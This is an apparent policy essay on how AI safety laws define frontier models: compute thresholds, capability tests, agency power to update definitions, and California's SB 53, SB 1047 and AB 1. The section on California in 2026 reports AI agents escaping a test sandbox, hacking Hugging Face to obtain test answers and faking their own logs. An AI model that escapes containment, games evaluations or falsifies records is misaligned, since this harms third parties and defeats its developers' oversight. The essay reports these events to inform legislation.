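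Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. A definition that only triggers reporting would also push developers this way, but less strongly than a limit on training would.

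Loss could still be useful in a statute as a reason to cover a model, but not as a reason to exempt one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A statute that uses loss should therefore cover a model if it exceeds the compute threshold or its loss falls below a set line, rather than requiring both. On Anthropic's scale, a line at 0.26 would cover both Fable models in the table, however little compute they took, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

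A legal test would need a common scale. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity scores vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Measuring loss per character would remove much of the tokenizer problem. To deal with differences in training data, Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The choice of text would matter, since *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

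No such shared scale exists yet, so legislators drafting a statute now have no number to put in the clause. They could start by requiring developers above the compute threshold to report their loss on a test set that the agency supplies. This would take developers little effort and give the agency evidence for setting a later threshold.

### Compute first, then tests

Koessler and colleagues would keep compute as the first filter and use capability as a key trigger for further safety measures. SB 53 has a weak version of this design. Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

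In a stronger version, the law or the agency would set the capabilities and the conditions of testing. A developer above 10^25 operations would have to test its model before releasing it or using it extensively in its own research. The heavier duties would apply only if the tests found a listed capability or could not rule one out. Compared with a single threshold of 10^26 that triggers all the duties, the results would be:

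| Model | Single threshold at 10^26 | Tests from 10^25, further duties by result |
|---|---|---|
| 8×10^25 operations, strong at cyberattacks | No duties | Tests, then full duties |
| 2×10^26 operations, tests rule out every listed capability | Full duties | Tests only |
| 2×10^25 operations, unremarkable | No duties | Tests only |
| 5×10^24 operations, distilled from a frontier model and dangerous | No duties | No duties unless the agency designates it |

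The first two rows support the combined design. The third row shows its cost. Developers would have to test dozens of models, which could be expensive if each needed trials with human volunteers. The law could reduce this cost by letting a developer skip the expensive tests if its model scores clearly lower on cheap general benchmarks than a similar model that has already passed those tests. The exemption should not cover models specially trained in biology or another listed field, because a general benchmark could miss what they had learned.

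The fourth row shows why designation is still necessary. A compute filter low enough to catch every distilled model would be impractical, so the agency needs the power to order tests when it has evidence about a particular model.

Incident reporting and security during training should continue to depend on compute, since they have to begin before any test result exists. Much depends on who carries out the tests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who can test unreleased models with access similar to employees'. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, would turn the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into mandatory standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. A state without a testing agency could begin by requiring developers to hire an independent evaluator and send the attorney general the full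 results, including the prompts, tools and query compute used to obtain each score.

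## Providing for the definition to change

Fixed thresholds go out of date. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that advances in computing could bring more developers under SB 53. A year later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that frontier models can also fall below the law's threshold.

If a statute sets the threshold, changing it takes another statute. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a California bill, AB 1, that would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. A California bill enacted in 2027 normally takes effect on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 53 did, unless two thirds of each house pass it as an urgency measure. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability falls to an eighth of its starting level in two years, and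 Congress could easily take longer than that to amend a federal statute.

An agency can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a statute, and it often knows the subject better. But *Legal Considerations* points out that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Many laws therefore combine the two, with a general definition in the statute and a more detailed one in regulations.

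### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has regulated computing power by number before. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer abroad if its speed exceeded a limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The government wanted to keep fast machines away from foreign nuclear weapons designers, among others. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limit changed:

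| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General limit |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones | China, Russia, India and others |
| February 2000 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian ones | Same group |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same group |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Same group |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Same group |

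The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years but only just kept up with ordinary products. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. The 2002 increase reportedly came because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips reached 190,000 MTOPS.

Presidents could raise the threshold, but its unit, MTOPS, was a bigger problem. A Stanford study for the government had concluded by the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Buyers could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into one fast system. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Government and industry experts told GAO that the measure was outdated and invalid.

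By then Congress had written the unit into law. A defence act of November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country such as China or Russia. The President could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they no longer had a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the act required them. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in 2003.

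In December 2005 the countries that coordinate export controls agreed on a different formula, which measures performance in weighted teraflops. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the United States might need Congress's approval to adopt it, because the act referred to MTOPS. The President adopted the formula in February 2006, about ten years after the Stanford study.

Requiring a justification did not improve the decisions much. Each time, the President had to tell Congress whether other countries already sold comparable computers, what military uses the faster machines would have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found the reports of 2000 inadequate, partly because the reports ignored clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis, five months after the increase to 190,000 had taken effect. GAO's *President's Justification of the High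 Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the 2006 report did not fully address the three questions either.

Training compute is a more robust measure than MTOPS in one respect. It counts all the operations in a training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the run over many slow machines. It has other weaknesses that changing the threshold would not fix, such as missing capabilities gained through distillation or by spending more compute on answering queries. The export limit only ever had to rise, whereas legislators may want to raise or lower an AI threshold.

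### Who can change the number

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and supplement the benchmarks and indicators in the definition, to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission adopts under powers in the original law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to block it and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can therefore respond to changes in how much capability a given amount of compute produces, as well as to growth in training runs.

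California's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have continued to apply until it acted.

Such a fallback matters because agencies are often late. The placeholder in Executive Order 14110 was the only threshold that applied under the order, because the Commerce Department never finished its permanent rule. A drafter should choose the fallback number as carefully as a permanent one.

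South Korea's AI Basic Act lets a presidential decree set the compute threshold rather than fixing it in the statute. The Act passed in January 2025 and took effect a year later, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry's notice of the planned decree put the threshold at 10^26 operations or more. The ministry cited the American figure as one reason. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, but would temporarily suspend fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

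Accounts of the final decree conflict. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a decree in force since 22 January 2026 that, together with the Act, sets baseline safety obligations. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the version the President signed on 21 January left out the working rules announced during drafting, which would include the 10^26 threshold. That omission would be surprising so soon after the ministry's announcement. Still, anyone citing 10^26 as Korean law should check the official text first.

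| Text | Who can make the change | What they can change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Threshold, benchmarks and indicators | 10^25 remains |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Compute thresholds only | 10^26 remains |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Anything | 10^26 remains |
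| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The President, by decree | The number | The decree's number remains |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce Department official | Thresholds, upwards only | 10^26 remains |

The FRONTIER Act's power to change the definition protects small developers from being covered as computing gets cheaper, but it can't be used to bring in efficient models that fall below the threshold. If Congress enacted the bill and later wanted to cover the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would have to pass another law.

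### California's yearly recommendations

The final version of SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to change the definitions by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology must instead review three definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

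The Act gives the California Department of Technology an aim for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The criteria the department must consider, as it lists them, include the practical ones from the July 2025 version: early determination, simplicity and verifiability by outsiders.

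A compute threshold lets developers determine early whether the law covers them, and it is fairly simple to apply if the law specifies which operations count. It is hard to verify, because SB 53 does not make developers disclose their training compute. A disclosure duty would fix this, but the department's task is limited to the three definitions. A capability test or a relative threshold would make it hard for developers to determine early whether they are covered.

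The criteria therefore favour keeping compute as the measure, but the aim of covering models at the frontier may require a different one. The Act does not specify whether the criteria or the aim should prevail.

The department must also consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider thresholds in international standards. It must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26, the department would need to explain why a lower threshold served those purposes better in order to recommend one.

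The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, but does not appear to have published the report by early December. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing when last checked in August. (The broader AI safety recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) are a separate document.)

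Besides lowering the compute threshold, AB 1 would define a large frontier developer by research spending of more than $100 million a year, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 53 uses revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. An agency that could adjust only that figure could not have switched the measure from revenue to research spending.

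### What federal law requires of an agency

Congress can give an agency more power than California gave its Department of Technology, but under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency would still normally have to set a new threshold through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which takes effect 30 to 60 days later. *Legal Considerations* estimates that it takes from several months to several years to reach the final rule.

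Rules with large economic effects also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews their costs and benefits. Its review typically adds several months.

Agencies can skip some of these steps if they have good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. A court may later reject an agency's claim of good cause, so it is safer to speed up the process in the statute. Congress can shorten the comment period, exempt threshold changes from White House review, or set a deadline for the final rule. But public comments can expose mistakes, and specialists would find many in a rule on counting operations.

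The agency must then be able to defend its definition in court. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. Justice Kagan's dissent gave AI as an example of a subject on which judges, rather than agencies, would now make technical decisions.

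*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", but its definition did not settle which motors were small. In 2010 the department adopted a range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so under *Chevron* the department won. Today the court would choose whichever of the two readings fitted the statute better, unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

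The same could happen to a compute threshold. Suppose Congress regulates "the most capable general-purpose AI models" and tells the Commerce Department to set security standards for them, without saying who decides which models these are. The department sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. A developer whose model took 2×10^25 operations to train could argue, much as the motor manufacturers did, that its model is nowhere near the most capable. A judge would then have to decide which models are.

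*Loper Bright* is much less of a problem if Congress expressly tells the agency to define the term. But the agency has only the power the statute gives it. If the statute lets it update "the quantity of computing power", it can replace 10^26 with 10^25. It probably can't add a capability test, count the compute used to answer queries, or base the threshold on research spending instead. If developers found a way to build dangerous models with very little training compute, the agency would be in the same position as the officials who could raise the MTOPS limit but needed a different measure.

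A very broad power is also risky because of the major questions doctrine. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the hypothetical example of a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set "technical conditions" for frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI system that needs little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised licensing on that basis, even though a capability test is arguably a technical condition.

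The nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle. It bars Congress from handing over its legislative power, but a statute satisfies it by giving the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in a 2019 dissent, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details, but the Court declined to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Still, courts expect more guidance from Congress when an agency has more power, so Congress would need to give the agency more guidance for a definition that triggers licensing than for one that triggers a short report.

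### Writing the power

A delegation can be short. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, refers to 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". This wording sets a starting number and would let the commission change it. By itself, it wouldn't let the commission use a different measure, and it doesn't specify the purpose of the adjustment.

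A fuller federal clause might read:

> The Secretary shall by rule define "frontier model" for the purposes of this Act, and shall review the definition at least once a year. The Secretary may raise or lower the threshold number of operations, change which operations count, and add or substitute measures of capability or research spending, so that the definition covers general-purpose models that could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk. Any such threshold must be between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Until a rule is in effect, or if a court sets the rule aside, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

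A court can see from the opening words that Congress gave the decision to the Secretary. Naming the other measures makes it harder to argue later that Congress had only compute in mind. The purpose stated in the second sentence is the intelligible principle, and it gives developers grounds to challenge a rule that covers plainly harmless models.

The Secretary can move the threshold only between 10^24 and 10^27 operations without returning to Congress. A dangerous model could one day fall below the lower limit, so the limits apply only to the number of operations, and the Secretary could still cover that model with a capability test.

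Congress can't copy the EU's method of supervision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give one of its houses a veto over executive decisions. Congress can cancel a rule by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution, and probably would if the rule came from the President's own administration. A US statute therefore has to rely more than an EU law would on the purpose and the range to limit how the executive changes the definition.

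*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it does not bind state courts when they review state agencies, but states set their own limits on agency rulemaking. California's rulemaking law requires a comment period of at least 45 days and a review by the Office of Administrative Law. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules because a state health council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A New York bill that let an agency reset the threshold would therefore need to state clearly which models and risks the legislature wanted to cover.

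### Automatic changes, expiry dates and discretion

A legislature that distrusts agencies could write future changes into the statute. SB 1047 did this for its $100 million cost condition, which was indexed to inflation. A compute threshold could also follow a schedule set in the statute, so that developers would know it years in advance and officials would have no discretion over it.

The rate is hard to choose. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 and halves every eight months, in line with the standard estimate of algorithmic progress. After three years it would be 4.4×10^24. But the estimate's likely range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. If the true halving time were 14 months, the threshold would by then be almost four times too low to track a fixed level of capability, and if it were five months, more than six times too high. Somebody would have to correct the schedule, because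 algorithmic progress has no official index that a statute can refer to, as inflation does.

A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a fixed date, which forces the legislature to look at the provision again. The Great American AI Act uses one for its three-year ban on state laws, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes. The supercomputer controls show why such a clause can be useful. Clinton could not end them without a repeal, and opponents did not have the votes for one. With a sunset clause, supporters of the controls would have needed to win a vote in both houses to keep them.

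Expiry is dangerous for a threshold, though, because if the definition lapses while the legislature is deadlocked, the duties no longer apply to anyone, including the developers everybody agrees should have them. A better use of the clause would be to make an agency's *changes* expire after, say, three years unless the legislature confirms them. If they expired, the statutory number would return. The agency could then act quickly, but only elected legislators could make its decision permanent. Developers would have to accept that the number might change back.

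Agency discretion handles surprises best, but it is the hardest approach for developers to plan around. An official under political pressure might also raise the threshold to exempt a favoured company. Publishing the reasons for a change helps only if someone can act on them, as the supercomputer reports show. A statute could let a court send a change back if the agency had not answered the questions the law required it to consider. For a state with no agency able to judge AI models, SB 53's recommendations are a reasonable start, and they would carry more weight if the legislature had to vote on them by a fixed date.

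Whoever makes the change, the law needs a rule for models that already exist. SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If California lowered the threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, a company that had trained one model with 2×10^25 operations in 2024 would become a frontier developer as soon as the change took effect. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would also need a published safety framework that day. The legislature could give newly covered developers six months to write one, and require release reports only for models they release after the change. A developer in the middle of a training run should get the same six months for its framework, but there is no reason to delay its duty to report critical safety incidents.

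## How California's definition performed in 2026

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The Act apparently did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. A lower compute threshold would probably not have changed this, because another definition in the Act limited the reporting requirement.

### The attack on Hugging Face

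On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without being instructed to. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

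In late August, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

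*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

### Why the incident was not clearly reportable

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The Act recognises four kinds:

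| Kind of incident | Further condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Did not involve the weights, and nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below both levels |
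| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

An autonomous cyberattack can count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but only if it does damage on the scale in the second row. The attack therefore had to meet every part of the fourth definition.

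When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was not clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or simply used every available means to finish the task. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they were deceptive. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment rather than to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

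The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena think an attack with no injuries and little financial damage is far from the mass harm the Act describes. Many improvements in AI capabilities also increase the potential for harm, so it is difficult to tell when an incident shows a *material* increase. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the Act covers the incident.

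Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, was more definite. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, he said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, by which he meant the definition of a reportable incident, not the compute threshold. But Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces the Act, has announced an investigation into the hack.

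Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the fourth definition is circular. A developer must report an incident only if it involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe, but the state needs the report to find out whether it met those conditions. New York and Illinois use an identical definition, so they have the same problem.

### Compute and internal use

Training compute was probably not why the law failed to cover the incident. Arnold and Llerena treat both models as frontier models, and Snow's explanation concerned the incident, not the models' size. But neither source gives a compute figure, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that a leading model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of OpenAI's models was, the duty to report incidents did not apply to it. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered that model, but OpenAI could still have argued that the attack met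 none of the law's four definitions of an incident.

One model was unreleased, but it was not exempt either, because the duty to report incidents applies to any frontier model whose training has passed the threshold, released or not. However, OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on a model it had not deployed, and it sent its summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence, so outsiders knew very little about what the model could do.

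On 21 August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend the Act's protections to models in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording describes the Hugging Face attack well but may be too narrow for others, because an agent could break into a website and shut it down without touching any confidential information. It would also leave out a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring.

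OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 could therefore make a monitoring duty a serious expense for many more developers, unless the law reserved it for large developers.

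### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom had signed it in 2024. He has a good case. Under the final text, developers would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The term included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. It did not require deception or injury.

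The incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed that, as it could dispute the last condition in SB 53. But breaking out of a test and attacking a real company is more clearly a failure of controls than it is deception, so the attorney general would have had an easier argument.

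SB 1047 would still not have covered the two OpenAI models as new models if each cost $100 million or less to train, in which case Wiener would be wrong. The bill's only advantage here was its definition of an incident.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, instead emphasises SB 1047's mandatory audits, which might have exposed weak controls before the attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

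Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services said that the Act was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

The Office of Emergency Services has a point, because AI companies suffer many ordinary security incidents that have nothing to do with dangerous models. A drafter could exclude these by requiring a report when a frontier model itself gains access to a computer system without authorisation from its developer or user. The Hugging Face attack would meet this test on the known facts, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents intended to deceive anyone. The test would also cover trivial cases,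 such as an agent that opens the wrong internal folder. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers report less urgent incidents periodically and in aggregate, which would limit the work of reporting these cases.

### What else the first year showed

Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the July attack, the public might have learned less from the report than from the company's own announcement. Arnold and Llerena say that the state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing its own reports on incidents.

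A duty to report would probably have been more useful in May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. If that activity had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June at the latest, about a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The investigators did not examine what OpenAI saw at the time, so it is unclear whether even a broader definition would have covered the activity.

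The best-known allegation that a company broke the Act was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety plan, not about which models the Act covers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the Act requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. Parts of OpenAI's plan were arguably unclear. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

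Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Without published compute figures, outsiders often can't even tell which models the Act covers.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is more favourable. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Midas Project's complaint offers some support for this view, since an outside group could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published framework. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against it, because companies disclosed the most important information voluntarily.

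In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, Singer and colleagues judge SB 53 partly by whether it gives the state evidence for future policy. They say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law's effects for years. State agencies currently have little control over that choice because they can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions.

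### The state's November report

On 18 November, Newsom's administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

The Governor of California's summary lists recommendations that go well beyond transparency. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

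None of the listed recommendations would change the threshold of 10^26 operations. However, the summary describes the baseline standards as rules for "all AI companies", which, read literally, would include a start-up that trained a small model for sorting invoices. A bill based on the recommendations would need either standards that such a company could easily meet or a threshold that exempted it.

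Testing during training also needs a definition that applies early enough. Under SB 53's definition, a model trained at a steady rate for 90 days, using 2×10^26 operations in total, would become a frontier model only on day 45. With a threshold of 10^25, it would become one on day 5. Lowering the threshold would therefore let testers examine much more of the run, as would extending the definition to models still in training.

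### AB 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December. It is still a bill, and the legislature may change it substantially. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) notes that lawmakers are revisiting SB 53 less than a year after it took effect. The attorney general is among AB 1's sponsors, and Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author.

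The bill would change several of the definitions on which SB 53's duties depend:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Critical safety incident | The four kinds above | Also covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
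| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Catastrophic risk | Does not name recursive self-improvement | Includes recursive self-improvement |

Under AB 1, developers would also have to assess the catastrophic risks of a frontier model before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. According to Newsweek, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release.

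Together, the two new numbers would bring in many more companies. A company that spends $100 million a year on frontier research can easily afford a run of 10^25 operations. A start-up with $30 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.5×10^26 operations has only SB 53's light duties. If it spent $233 million a year on frontier research, it would have the full duties under AB 1, including an evaluator from the state. By contrast, SB 27 limits research only at developers that spend more than $1 billion a year.

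Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects the legislature to fix its "technical issues". Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the bill, has invited suggestions for improving it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks an enormous amount of work remains on AB 1 and SB 27.

Reusing SB 53's defined terms for much heavier powers could cause one such problem. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, the state could use emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident. If the power to issue them depends on that term, every event added to the list of reportable incidents also becomes a possible ground for suspending a model. Legislators might then keep the list short to limit the emergency power, which would leave the state with too few reports. Arnold and Llerena recommend a wide definition for light reporting duties and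 a narrow one for more demanding disclosures. AB 1 could apply the same principle by defining a "reportable incident" broadly and an "emergency" separately.

Adding recursive self-improvement to the definition of catastrophic risk could have similar side effects. SB 53 uses that definition in its rules on safety frameworks, risk assessments and misleading statements, and in the fourth kind of critical safety incident. If AB 1 keeps this structure, the change would affect all of these provisions.

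### What a lower threshold would have changed

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, as in July, without injuring anyone. Whether the developer has to report it depends on the model's training compute and on the definition of an incident:

| Model's training compute | SB 53 today | Only the threshold falls to 10^25 | Only the incident definition widens | Both change |
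|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26 operations | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| 5×10^25 operations | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |

The legislature could cover an escape by the larger model by widening the definition of an incident, but to cover one by the smaller model it would also have to lower the compute threshold. A wider definition alone would still miss an escape by most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

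A lower threshold alone would have required a public report under SB 53 with the release of each of those Claude models, provided training it took more than 10^25 operations. It would not have required a public report on OpenAI's unreleased model.

A lower threshold also wouldn't help the state find companies that wrongly conclude the law doesn't apply to them. AB 1's evaluators wouldn't find them either, because they would work only inside companies already known to be large frontier developers. To give the state a way to check, a short clause could require any company that spends more than $100 million a year on AI research to report the training compute of its largest model.

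## Testing a draft definition against worked cases

California learned from a real attack that its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow. Before introducing a bill, a drafter can find many gaps more easily by inventing a few models and working out what the text would require for each. The six models here include one that the law is clearly meant to cover, two close to a numerical limit, and two that a company built from someone else's work.

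| Case | Model | Training compute | Developer | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language model with open weights | 2.2×10^26 | $3 billion revenue | $220 million |
| B | The most capable model on the market | 8×10^25 | $20 billion revenue | $80 million |
| C | Language model from a start-up | 3×10^26 | $40 million revenue | $300 million |
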